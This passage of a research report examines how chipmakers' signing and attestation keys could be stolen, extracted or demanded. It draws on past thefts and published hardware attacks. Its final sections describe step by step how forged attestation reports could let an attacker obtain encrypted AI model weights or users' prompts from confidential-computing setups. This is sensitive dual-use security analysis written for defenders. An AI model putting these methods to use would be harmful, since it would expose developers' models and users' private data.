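The deadline passed without any reported release of Nvidia's data. In early December, news reports still described the claim as unconfirmed.

#### INC Ransom

On 3 December, another gang, INC Ransom, said it had about 650 gigabytes of Nvidia's files and would publish them in roughly 21 days, which puts the deadline around Christmas Eve. Unlike The Gentlemen, it posted samples: 25 images that it said came from internal records. The fullest list of the alleged contents is from Faisal (2026), in *Ransomware Group Claims It Stole 650 GB of Nvidia Data*, a summary of other outlets' reporting. It includes:

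- project documents, design files, parts lists and test material from 2019 to 2026
- plans and prototypes, including work on the Vera Rubin platform
- drivers, and software that Nvidia shares only under non-disclosure agreements
- firmware and debugging material for three server components, the BIOS, the BMC and the CPLD
- plans for data centres, and details of joint projects with customers such as Oracle and Meta

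The firmware is the item most relevant to hardware security, but all three components are on the server's boards and outside the GPU's root of trust. The BIOS starts the main processor. The BMC, or baseboard management controller, is a small computer that operators use to manage a server remotely. A CPLD is a simple programmable chip that typically switches on a board's parts in the right order. Studying their firmware could help an attacker find a way into a server. A BMC also often handles firmware updates for other parts, though the GPU would still check its own firmware.

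"Debugging material" could mean anything from a manual to a tool that enables locked functions. The published descriptions don't mention debug-unlock credentials, signing keys or certificates. But the MSI files did contain keys alongside source code, so only a search of the whole collection could rule out such items.

The samples may have come from a supplier. Rasa Jurgutytė of Cybernews examined some of them and found data-centre configurations and component comparisons, with references to Ingrasys, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn that builds AI servers for Nvidia's chips. A server builder would need the board firmware, parts lists and debugging tools reportedly in the samples. Some images reportedly carry the words "NVIDIA Confidential", but Nvidia would also put that mark on documents it gives to suppliers. However, Nvidia's own files about its servers would also refer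 to Ingrasys, so the source remains uncertain.

EconoTimes' *INC Ransom Claims 650 GB of Files Came From Nvidia* (2026) reports that nobody has independently verified the files or their source, and that Nvidia had not specifically addressed the claim by 4 December. In November, Nvidia said it had found no sign of a break-in, but it was responding to a claim by another gang, The Gentlemen. It is unclear whether the two gangs' claims have a common origin. By 6 December, neither gang had published evidence that it held a secret from any chip's root of trust.

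### Do states steal keys from suppliers?

An extortionist wants something the victim will pay to keep private. An intelligence agency may want a supplier's keys because they give it access to thousands of other targets. States also steal chip designs to help their own industries, but a stolen design does not give the same direct access to customers. Foreign agencies are interested in Nvidia. In November 2026, Nvidia's board opened an inquiry into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The board said it had no reason to believe that company secrets were compromised.

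#### Gemalto's SIM card keys

Each SIM card contains a secret key, $K_i$, and the phone network has a copy. When a phone connects to an older, second-generation (2G) network, the network sends it a random number $r$, and both sides calculate

$$K_c = f(K_i, r)$$

where $f$ is a one-way function and $K_c$ is the key that encrypts the call. An eavesdropper can pick up $r$ from the air, but needs $K_i$ to calculate $K_c$. Someone with a stock of stolen $K_i$ values could decrypt calls without help from the operator or a court. They could even decrypt calls that they had recorded before they got the keys.

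Gemalto, a Dutch company, was the largest maker of SIM cards and had to send operators the keys for the cards it sold them. In February 2015, The Intercept published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to the documents, in 2010 the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, looked for files of such keys in the emails of people who worked for SIM makers and phone companies. In one two-week trial, they obtained 85,000 keys from six email addresses. GCHQ also claimed in a slide that it had access to Gemalto's entire network.

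Less than a week later, Gemalto said that the two agencies had probably attacked it in 2010 and 2011. It said they had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale, because by 2010 it was using a secure transfer system with most customers. It also said that stolen keys would have worked only against 2G networks. An investigation of a few days could hardly have ruled out a five-year-old theft by two of the world's most capable agencies. But even on Gemalto's account, the agencies had gone after copies of keys travelling between supplier and customer, so they did not have to extract anything from a SIM card.

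#### RSA's SecurID seeds

A SecurID token is a small device that shows a new code every minute. Employees type the code, with a PIN or password, to log in to their company's network. The token calculates the code $c$ from a secret seed $s$ and the time $t$:

$$c = f(s, t)$$

The company's server has the same seed and repeats the calculation. The token's maker, RSA, also kept copies of its customers' seeds.

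In March 2011, intruders sent some RSA employees an email with the subject "2011 Recruitment Plan". The attached spreadsheet exploited an unknown flaw in Adobe Flash and gave the intruders control of a computer, from which they moved through the network. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2021 that they reached the server that stored the seeds and copied them to a hacked machine at a hosting company. RSA's staff were watching, but they got to that machine just too late to delete the files.

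RSA disclosed the attack within days, but did not say that the seeds had been stolen. In May, the defence company Lockheed Martin detected an intrusion into its network. RSA confirmed in June that the attackers had used information from the March theft as part of the attack, and offered many customers replacement tokens. About 40 million tokens were in use, and RSA's parent company set aside $66 million for the response. Lockheed Martin said it had stopped the attack before losing any customer, programme or employee data. The director of the NSA later told the US Senate that China was behind the theft from RSA.

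Several former RSA executives told Greenberg that nobody had ever proved that the stolen seeds played a part at Lockheed Martin. But RSA confirmed a link in 2011 even though it had strong reasons to deny one, so the earlier account seems more credible. The seeds alone would not have been enough, because the attackers also had to find out which employee had which token and get that employee's PIN or password.

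#### The Stuxnet certificates

Stuxnet was malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, and experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. Its makers signed its Windows drivers with a private key that belonged to Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company, so that the drivers would install without raising suspicion. Researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, and the certificate authority revoked Realtek's certificate in July. Within days, researchers found a related driver with the signature of JMicron, another Taiwanese chip company.

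Both companies had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, which led to speculation that an agent had walked in and copied the keys. The keys could also have been stolen over the internet, and nobody has publicly established how they were taken. The signatures only helped Stuxnet get past Windows. It relied on other flaws to spread, and on detailed knowledge of Siemens industrial controllers to do the damage.

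These were driver certificates, like the ones that Lapsus$ took from Nvidia, and could not sign firmware for Realtek's or JMicron's chips. Even so, the thefts show that a state was willing to steal from hardware companies unconnected to its target just to make its malware look like their software. Kaspersky found another case in 2015, in which the spying malware Duqu 2.0 had used a certificate from Foxconn, the parent company of Ingrasys.

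#### Microsoft's signing key and Storm-0558

When a user logs in to Microsoft's email service, the service issues a signed token, and the mail server accepts anyone who presents a valid one. In May 2023, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began using a stolen signing key to make its own tokens, which let it read mailboxes without passwords.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts only. It stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, so this one still worked seven years after it was created. Microsoft's mail software also failed to check whether a consumer key had signed a token for a business or government account. The group used this flaw to enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated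 the case. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group stole the key. In September 2023, Microsoft had suggested that a crashing system saved the key in an error report in 2021, that staff moved the report to a less secure network, and that the group found it there through an engineer's hacked account. Microsoft later admitted that it had never found an error report containing the key. The board also noted that researchers had linked the same group to the 2011 attack on RSA.

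### When a government demands the keys

A government with authority over a supplier may be able to demand its secrets instead of stealing them. In 2013, the FBI wanted to monitor one user of Lavabit, a small American email service. The user was widely understood to be Edward Snowden. A court ordered the owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the private encryption keys that protected the traffic of all of Lavabit's roughly 400,000 users. Levison first supplied them as eleven pages of tiny, barely legible print. After the court imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, he handed over usable copies and closed the service. An appeals court upheld the penalty on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the government had the right to demand the keys.

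Apple's position in a 2016 dispute with the FBI was closer to a chipmaker's. To get into the locked iPhone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write and sign software that would remove the limit on passcode guesses. The phone would run only software with Apple's signature. Apple refused. In a footnote to a court filing, the US Justice Department said it could not modify the software itself without the source code and Apple's signing key. It had not asked for these because it expected Apple to find that even less acceptable, but it said Apple could hand them over as an alternative. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so this question also went unanswered.

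Other countries have written such powers into law. A British law from 2000 lets the authorities require a person to disclose an encryption key, and can make it a crime to tell anyone about the demand. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist intelligence work and keep it secret.

An HSM gives little protection against a legal order, because the order can require the company to sign a particular file, as in the Apple case. Firmware that the maker did not want to release would then carry a genuine signature. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google are all American, so the US government has the most obvious leverage over the makers of AI accelerators. Another government might also have leverage if a maker keeps provisioning keys at factories in that government's territory. There is no public evidence that any government has made such a demand of an accelerator maker, though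 a secrecy order could prevent the maker from disclosing it.

### Why a theft might stay hidden

There is fairly firm evidence that intruders get into chipmakers' networks and that states seek out suppliers' keys to reach other targets. No theft of an AI accelerator's root keys is publicly known, but the four state cases suggest that such a theft might not have become public.

| Case | What the thieves took | Closest equivalent at an accelerator maker | How it came to light |
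|---|---|---|---|
| Gemalto, 2010–2011 | Copies of the secrets in SIM cards | Database of device secrets | A leaked document, about five years later |
| RSA, 2011 | Copies of the seeds in tokens | Database of device secrets | RSA noticed the intruders during the theft |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | Two chip companies' driver-signing keys | Driver-signing keys, and more loosely firmware-signing keys | Researchers found the signed malware |
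| Storm-0558, 2023 | A key for signing login tokens | Key of an online attestation service | A customer noticed odd activity in its mailboxes |

Only RSA detected the theft while it was happening. Copying a key leaves the original in place, and an HSM can log only the signatures it makes itself, not those a thief makes elsewhere with a copy. Records of the break-in may not last. Microsoft said it no longer had the logs that might have shown how its key got out, because it had not kept them long enough.

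The known break-ins at chipmakers also overrepresent extortion gangs, which announce themselves, as they did at MSI and Nvidia. A spy agency would probably save a firmware-signing key for a few valuable targets, because each use risks exposing it. Spies can go unnoticed for a long time. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that a group linked to China had been in the chipmaker NXP's network for more than two years. NXP learned of the intrusion only after the same group attacked an airline.

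A chipmaker that discovered a theft might hesitate to announce it. US rules require listed companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the company makes that decision, and the attorney general can delay the report on national security grounds. A maker that cannot replace the keys in chips it has already sold would also have a legitimate reason to wait, because announcing the theft would show other attackers what to look for.

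Customers would have trouble discovering the theft themselves. The forged tokens that Storm-0558 used passed every check, and the State Department caught the intrusion only because it had paid for detailed logs of access to its mailboxes and had written its own rule to flag unusual entries. A company that sends its data to a fake GPU has no such log, because the thief reads the data on a machine the company does not control.

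## What happens when chip keys are exposed without a theft from the maker?

Researchers have extracted secret keys from finished chips, guessed one key, and found ways to make chips accept code that the maker never signed. Their published results show what an attacker can do with a lost secret, and suggest that an attacker may not need to break into a chipmaker to get one.

### Intel's attestation keys and the memory bus

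In autumn 2025, two research teams published three attacks on server TEEs: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board between a server's memory modules and their slots. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the first two work only on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which Intel's and AMD's latest TEEs use.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness, which is that the processor encrypts its memory deterministically. In outline, the encrypted value is

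$$c = E_K(a, p)$$

where $p$ is the data, $a$ is its physical address and $K$ is the processor's memory key. The same data at the same address always produces the same $c$ until the key changes. An observer cannot decrypt $c$ but can recognise it when it appears again. Suppose a program repeatedly writes "yes" or "no" to one address. Once an observer has worked out that "yes" appears as 4f and "no" as b2, the encryption no longer hides the answers.

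A program that signs a message can leak its private key in a similar way, because the key determines which values the program fetches from memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recovered an Intel key after observing a single signing operation. They note that Intel's earlier TEE for PCs did not have this weakness. Intel changed the encryption for servers to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

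The researchers recovered the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies a processor's attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. CENSUS had written that only Intel could access the key's private part, but the researchers extracted it using tools that included a soldering iron. The processor had the status "UpToDate", the highest trust level in Intel's scheme, so it was not missing any updates. With the key, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign reports for protected virtual machines that did not exist.

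The equipment cost less than $1,000, mostly because the researchers bought outdated instruments second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail took about 15. The essay adds that the TEE.fail team forged a report that passed Intel's checks at the highest trust level despite its nonsensical measurements. A careful customer would have rejected those measurements, but a forger can just as easily write the expected ones.

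On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted a signing key from software inside a protected virtual machine. The key belonged to the software's owner and was not one of AMD's attestation keys, so the attack exposes customers' secrets but does not by itself let anyone forge AMD's reports.

### A borrowed Nvidia report

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's attestation without extracting an Nvidia key. They took a report from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own. They tested this on two applications, one for running Jupyter notebooks and one for chatting with a language model. Both used dstack, a toolkit for running software inside TDX, and both accepted the GPU's report while the work ran without any TEE protection.

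Every check on the GPU's report passed because a genuine GPU had signed it. The report identifies the GPU and its firmware, but not the virtual machine using the GPU. Normally, a customer relies on the CPU's attestation to show that honest software requested the GPU's report. An attacker who can forge the CPU's attestation can remove that safeguard.

Tying each GPU report to one virtual machine would stop this kind of borrowing, but an attacker with a forged Intel report could still attach a real GPU to an unprotected virtual machine. The GPU would attest correctly, and the attacker could read the session keys from the virtual machine's memory.

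Nvidia doesn't seem to have announced a fix since the attack. Intel's combined check still uses separate evidence from the CPU and the GPU. Trusted I/O should connect the GPU more closely to a particular virtual machine, but the customer would still have to trust the CPU's report.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Neither CPU maker plans to repair the weakness on existing processors. Intel's short announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as platforms the research covers, and says Intel still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel also told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption through a microcode update, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable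 until their owners replace them.

AMD has added a limited defence against BadRAM, a related attack in which altered memory modules misreport their size. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's firmware now checks at start-up whether two memory addresses lead to the same place, and the attestation report shows whether that check has run. Battering RAM avoids the check by creating the false addresses after the machine has started.

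The makers' position is reasonable for customers of a large cloud company. The essay from Ritual describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres, and an outsider would struggle to attach anything to a server there. But a TEE is also meant to protect data from the machine's owner, who has all the physical access these attacks require. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, points out that Nvidia, AMD and Intel all assure customers that data stays safe even if an attacker has fully compromised the operating system. A customer could easily assume that this covers a dishonest operator who tampers with the hardware.

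The gap is widest in blockchain networks, where anyone with a valid attestation report can join from any location. The WireTap team used a forged report to join a test version of one such network, Secret Network, and received the secret seed that its members share. Chuang and colleagues write that several projects have since started to verify that a TEE is in a known cloud data centre, or to accept only listed processors.

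### The unlocking of Nvidia's CMP 170HX

In 2021, Nvidia launched the CMP 170HX, a card for mining cryptocurrency. It contains the same GA100 chip as the A100 AI accelerator, but Nvidia slowed its calculations and limited its usable memory to 8 or 10 GB. In 2026, researchers removed most of these limits without any of Nvidia's signing keys. This is the best public evidence of how useful an accelerator maker's lesser firmware secrets are to an attacker.

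In *FACEB13D exploit*, a talk at a conference in Darmstadt on 13 September, Krohn (2026) explained what had gone wrong. Nvidia ships each piece of firmware in two versions, one for production and one for testing, and encrypts and signs them with different keys. The test version used a weak form of encryption that turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, so repeated padding showed up as a pattern. The researchers could use this pattern to test guesses at the key, which was a simple rearrangement of a well-known constant.

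The test key let the researchers read the code. In one module they found a buffer overflow, a common flaw in which a program accepts more data than it has room for. They used it to take control of the module and lift the card's restrictions. Krohn reports 200 TFLOPS (trillion calculations per second) and 64 GB of usable memory.

Secure boot did not prevent this because the module was genuine and Nvidia had signed it. The signature showed that Nvidia had approved the code, but the code contained a serious mistake.

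Other evidence supports the result, though perhaps not the full speed. A user who rented eight unlocked cards reported 163 to 171 TFLOPS in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. 8-bit integer calculations were still much slower than on an A100.

Jon Pry of Arizona State University had described such a flaw before the talk, in a June paper on a buffer overflow in Nvidia's Falcon control processors. King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears!* (2026) says Pry removed the limits through software alone, without signing keys or debugging connections. Roughly two months later, the academic result had become a tool for ordinary owners. By 18 August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* was reporting on software that raised the memory from 8 to 64 GB on one version of the card and from 10 to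 40 GB on the other.

A firmware encryption key is among the least powerful secrets a chipmaker holds, and this one was only for test firmware. It was valuable because it let outsiders read the code and find a flaw. A thief with Nvidia's source code could look for flaws without having to guess how the code works.

The result also depended on two mistakes by Nvidia, a guessable key and an exploitable flaw in signed code, both in a design that predates the H100 and its confidential mode. King of Computer Media presents Pry's paper as a challenge to confidential computing on newer GPUs, because they also rely on privileged firmware. The warning is fair, but nobody has publicly shown the same attack on an H100 or Blackwell GPU. Nvidia keeps most of that firmware secret, so outsiders have had little chance to examine it, and the lack of published attacks is weak evidence that it is sound.

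#### Changing the fuses

In November, a second method changed the fuses themselves. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) describes disturbing the chip's power supply in a way that let Kate set fuses of her choice. She obtained 80 GB of memory, and *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* (Ernicke) reports that this worked on nine of the ten cards she examined. Kate also measured about 1.2 times the speed of a standard A100, but *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026) cautions that this comparison relies on a single benchmark. Kate told Nvidia before publishing, and another researcher had independently found the same vulnerability.

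Kate argues that because fuses are permanent, setting one should only ever make a chip more restricted. On the GA100, however, setting certain extra fuses relaxes the restrictions. She used this to change the card's features and does not report changing any keys, but fuses also hold the values that secure boot depends on. On AMD's processors, researchers have replaced the maker's key with their own by setting fuses.

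### Extracting keys from AMD processors

AMD's CPUs matter for accelerator security because Nvidia's confidential computing can rely on them for the CPU's part of the proof. Researchers have extracted attestation secrets from AMD's CPUs several times since 2019. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) recounts the history.

In the first version of AMD's SEV, each processor had one unchanging attestation key that replaceable firmware could read. In 2019, researchers showed that an attacker could reinstall old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key and forge attestation reports for any firmware version. Updating the firmware did not help because the stolen key remained valid. AMD responded by introducing versioned keys in SEV-SNP, so that old firmware cannot calculate the keys of newer versions.

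That defence relies on the root seed, from which the processor derives all the versions, staying secret. In 2021, a team led by Robert Buhren made AMD processors skip a signature check by disturbing their voltage during start-up. The team could then run its own firmware and extract the secrets of three processor generations. The attack usually required opening the server.

Shen and Qin got the root seed through software alone, on the EPYC processors known as Milan. Two design mistakes made this possible:

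- **The signature covered the wrong data.** AMD signed the encrypted firmware instead of the code that the processor would run after decryption. Someone who could interfere with the decryption key could therefore change the code without invalidating the signature. The key that protected the decryption was identical in every Milan processor.
- **Software could write to secret fuses.** The processor stopped firmware from reading the root seed but did not stop it from setting nearby fuses. The researchers could add a hash of their own public key, after which the processor accepted firmware that they had signed.

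AMD knew about the first mistake in 2021. It stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the version number, so an attacker who went back to the old firmware would get only outdated keys. Shen and Qin agree that this would have worked if the fuses had been secure. But with the root seed, they could forge reports for any version, including ones AMD had not yet released.

In its notice about the first mistake, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, AMD calls the exploit a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021 and says the attack is not possible on modern firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the fuse problem in April 2026, AMD replied that no action was necessary because an attacker had to exploit the older flaw first.

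For Milan, this answer is less convincing than Shen and Qin's argument, because a dishonest cloud operator can reinstall the old, vulnerable firmware. Milan has no mechanism for refusing it, and AMD cannot change the read-only code in finished processors. The newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check the decrypted code, which blocks the first route.

### AMD's microcode signature flaw

In 2025, Google disclosed a flaw that let attackers do without AMD's signing key altogether. AMD's signature on a microcode update covers a hash of the file. If an attacker can build a second file $f'$ such that

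$$H(f') = H(f)$$

then AMD's signature on the genuine file $f$ also fits $f'$. This should be impractical, but AMD had used a weak hash function. Google's researchers could make a processor accept microcode that AMD had never signed.

The microcode flaw CVE-2024-56161 had much the same effect as stealing AMD's private key, although the key stayed secret. heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* lists the EPYC 7001, 7002, 7003 and 9004 series as affected. An attacker needed administrator access to each machine, which a cloud operator already has. AMD's bulletin rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10.

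Unlike MSI, AMD could repair machines it had already sold. It released new microcode, along with new SEV firmware for some platforms, and a customer's virtual machine can use the attestation report to confirm that the repair is in place. The repair worked because the flaw was in how the processor checked signatures. If someone had stolen the key itself, better checking would not have distinguished the thief's updates from AMD's.

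### Could someone calculate a signing key?

An RSA key's security depends on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the two large prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. Anyone who finds them can calculate the private key. The chipmaker would have no break-in to discover, because the attacker would need only the public key, which is often in the firmware files.

Factoring advanced rapidly in 2026. In September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit RSA challenge number with help from the company's AI model Claude. In November, Google DeepMind reported weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA.

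The keys on current accelerators, where their sizes are public, are well beyond these results. Nvidia's driver sends the FSP a 3,072-bit RSA key when a Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts. For large numbers, the work $W$ that the best publicly known general method needs to factor $N$ grows roughly as

$$W(N) \approx \exp\left(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

By this estimate, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, which puts it within reach of a well-funded attacker. Factoring a 3,072-bit number takes about $10^{17}$ times as much work as the 896-bit one. More computers would not make that feasible, although a much better method might.

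Factoring does not help against elliptic-curve signatures, which rely on a different mathematical problem. The H100's identity key is a 384-bit elliptic-curve key, and Asad and colleagues say that AMD signs its attestation reports with a key of the same type and size. Caliptra adds a second signature that resists quantum computers.

Key sizes are less well documented for older firmware such as the A100's start-up code and AMD's processor firmware, which both carry RSA signatures. There is no evidence that any accelerator still relies on a 1,024-bit key. If one did and someone broke the key, its maker could face MSI's problem, because a key's hash fused into a chip is as hard to replace when the key is broken as when it is stolen.

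### Is it easier to extract a key than to steal one?

The table compares these methods with a theft from the maker. The visibility entries are partly judgements, because criminals, unlike researchers, usually don't announce their work.

| Method | Cost and access | Chips affected | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory interposer, as in TEE.fail | Under $1,000 and physical access to a server | One processor's identity, which the attacker can use for many fake machines | Very low on the attacker's own server; high in a guarded data centre |
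| Software extraction from AMD's Milan | Administrator access and considerable skill | One processor at a time | Low; the maker sees nothing |
| Finding a flaw in Nvidia's firmware, as on the CMP 170HX | A cheap card and considerable skill | Potentially every card of that model, but each owner must run the tool | Low until someone publishes |
| AMD's microcode signature flaw | Administrator access | Four EPYC series, until their owners install the update | Attestation shows whether a machine has the repair |
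| Factoring a 3,072-bit signing key | Out of reach with known methods | Probably one product line | Very low |
| Theft of the maker's firmware-signing or provisioning keys | A break-in at a well-defended company, or help from an insider | One product line, or any number of fake chips | Low if the intruder copies the key unnoticed |

If an attestation key costs less than $1,000 to extract, breaking into a chipmaker might seem pointless. The usual reply is that extraction yields only one machine's keys at a time, but one machine's key can be enough to forge attestation for many. An attacker can buy one Intel server, extract its key in private, and use it to sign reports for as many fake machines as they like. Those reports could fool any customer who accepts every genuine Intel processor.

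An attacker who extracts a key from one processor would find it harder to keep deceiving verifiers than one who has the provisioning authority's key. Intel can revoke the certificate of a processor whose key has leaked, and the attacker then has to buy another processor and extract its key. Customers who accept only listed processors are safe unless the attacker extracts a key from one on the list. Someone with the provisioning authority's key could certify a new identity whenever a verifier rejected the last one, without buying any hardware.

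An extracted attestation key also cannot sign firmware, so the attacker cannot use it to alter chips in other people's data centres. To extract secrets from those machines with an interposer, the attacker would need physical access to each one. The essay from Ritual calls such an attack "loud", because someone has to get equipment past the guards and attach it to a running server, and several people are likely to know about it. A stolen firmware-signing key would work on every chip in the product line, although the thief would still need a way to install the firmware.

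Nobody has publicly extracted the identity key of an Nvidia H100 or later GPU, so extraction is not yet a proven alternative to theft for these chips. The GPU's memory is inside the chip package, which leaves no slot for an interposer like the one used in TEE.fail. TEE.fail needed only a borrowed GPU attestation report, not the GPU's key, because the attack could forge the Intel half of the proof.

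When a maker puts the same secret in every chip, an attacker is no longer limited to one machine at a time. They have to extract the shared key only once, from any chip they can buy, and if the key is in fuses or read-only code, the maker cannot change it on chips already sold. The key that protected firmware decryption on Milan was one such key. In March 2026, the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted another, which protects the SGX secrets in the fuses of Intel's Gemini Lake, a line of processors for inexpensive PCs.

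## How would stolen keys expose AI models and user data in confidential computing?

AI developers and cloud companies increasingly encrypt AI models' weights and users' prompts and let only attested machines decrypt them. An attacker could gain access to the weights and prompts by forging attestation reports, using either keys stolen from a chipmaker or a key extracted from a single processor, as in TEE.fail.

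*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes three parties who don't trust one another. The model's owner wants to hide the weights, users want to hide their prompts and the model's answers, and the service provider, usually a cloud company, wants to show that it can't see the weights or the users' data. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, is not yet practical for large AI models, so all three rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE).

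### How key release works

The developer encrypts the weights $W$ with a data key $d$. It then encrypts $d$ with a master key $k$, which stays inside a key management service:

$$C = E_d(W), \qquad c = E_k(d)$$

The developer can keep $C$ and $c$ in ordinary cloud storage, since both are useless without $k$. When a server needs the model, the design in the white paper works roughly as follows:

1. The cloud company starts an approved loading program inside a TEE and copies in $C$ and $c$. The program contains no secrets of its own, because anyone could find them by studying its code.
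2. The program generates a temporary key pair and connects to the key service.
3. It sends the service $c$ and a signed attestation report, which includes the temporary public key $p$.
4. The service checks the report. If the report passes, the service uses $k$ to recover $d$ and sends back $d$ encrypted with $p$:

$$r = E_p(d)$$

5. The program decrypts $r$ with its temporary private key, uses $d$ to decrypt the weights, and loads them onto the accelerator.

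Commercial versions divide the work in step 4. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a broker that hands out the secrets and a separate attestation service that checks the evidence. Red Hat sells software that follows the same pattern. It checks the CPU's report itself, but by default it forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia's online service and needs no GPU reference measurements of its own. With that default, Nvidia decides whether the GPU qualifies for the developer's key.

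A user's software can protect prompts in a similar way without a key service. It checks the machine's report, then encrypts the prompt with the public key in that report. Google Cloud offers a software kit that sets up this kind of attested connection between a customer's app and a model server.

### What happens when the report is forged?

Suppose an attacker has copied $C$ and $c$ from storage and can forge both the CPU's and the GPU's evidence. The attacker's computer is an ordinary server with no TEE. The key service sends it the random number 3364. The attacker generates a key pair with the public key $p'$, writes a report containing 3364, $p'$ and the measurements of the approved program, and signs it. The certificates lead to the right roots, so the service returns

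$$r' = E_{p'}(d)$$

The attacker has the matching private key, so they can recover $d$ and then $W$. The key service has followed its rules, and its log shows another successful start of the approved program.

One such request is enough to steal the model's weights, because the attacker would keep a readable copy even if the developer later blocked the forged identity and encrypted the model again under a new key.

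An attacker with only Nvidia's provisioning key would have more work to do, because they could not forge the CPU's half. They could run the developer's approved program in a genuine Intel or AMD TEE and connect it to a fake GPU. The key service would release $d$ to the program, which would decrypt the weights and send them to the fake GPU. But the fake would have to imitate a real GPU well enough for Nvidia's driver to work with it, which is much harder than forging a report.

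A CPU maker's attestation keys may therefore be more useful than Nvidia's for stealing weights. Someone who can forge the CPU's evidence controls the program that receives $d$, and may be able to use a report from any genuine GPU, as TEE.fail demonstrated. The key that signs Nvidia's verification tokens is less useful against Red Hat's default setup than against a customer who accepts a token from the operator, because the attestation service in Red Hat's setup contacts Nvidia directly and a thief would also have to intercept that connection.

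To read prompts, the attacker has to get the user's software to connect to the attacker's machine. The software would accept the forged report and encrypt the prompt with $p'$. The attacker could read the prompt, pass it on to the real service and return the real answer, so the user might notice nothing. This works only while the attacker can divert the traffic. Prompts that users have already sent to a genuine machine stay secret, because only that machine has the private key that decrypts them.

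Stored data can be more exposed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which users encrypt their data through a key service that lets only attested machines decrypt it. An attacker with a forged attestation report could decrypt everything encrypted under the same key, including old data.

### What else does the attacker need?

The attacker needs a copy of the encrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that developers can store these less securely than the decrypted ones. This is sensible as long as attestation works, but it makes the weights easier to steal for someone who can forge attestation. They also warn that thieves may copy encrypted weights now and wait for a way to decrypt them. A later theft from a chipmaker could provide one, but only if the key service still held the matching master key and still released it for that version of the program.

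A model's size can also slow the theft. The largest models have up to a few trillion parameters. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up a terabyte, and copying them over a connection limited to 100 kilobytes per second would take about 116 days. For this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, proposes a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth to stop weights from leaving even if the other defences fail. The limit applies to data leaving the area where machines work with the weights, so it does not protect an encrypted copy in cloud storage elsewhere.

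The attacker must also be able to reach the key service, and some services accept requests only from particular accounts or networks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline except when a server has to load the weights. A forged request at an unexpected time would then fail or stand out in the logs.

Finally, the attacker may have to get past **identity and location checks**. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* notes that a cloud verifier can check whether a device came through the expected supply chain and is in the expected data centre, but not every verifier does. In a sample result published by Red Hat, the CPU and GPU both pass overall, although each scores 0 for its identity as an individual machine. Red Hat counts only scores of 2 or more as affirming. An invented machine is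 much more likely to pass a policy like this than a check against a list of known chips.

| Requirement | Insider at the cloud company | Outside criminal | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to forge reports | Unlikely to have a chipmaker's keys, but could extract one processor's key | The same, unless a chipmaker's key leaks or someone sells it | Most likely to steal a chipmaker's keys or demand them |
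| Encrypted weights | May have access through normal work | Must break into the storage account | Could break in, recruit an insider or put pressure on a local data centre |
| Route to the key service | May be able to start a machine on the right network | Must take over an account or a machine | Could use either method |
| Identity and location checks | Knows which machines are on the list and where they are | Hard to pass without inside help | Easier with inside help |

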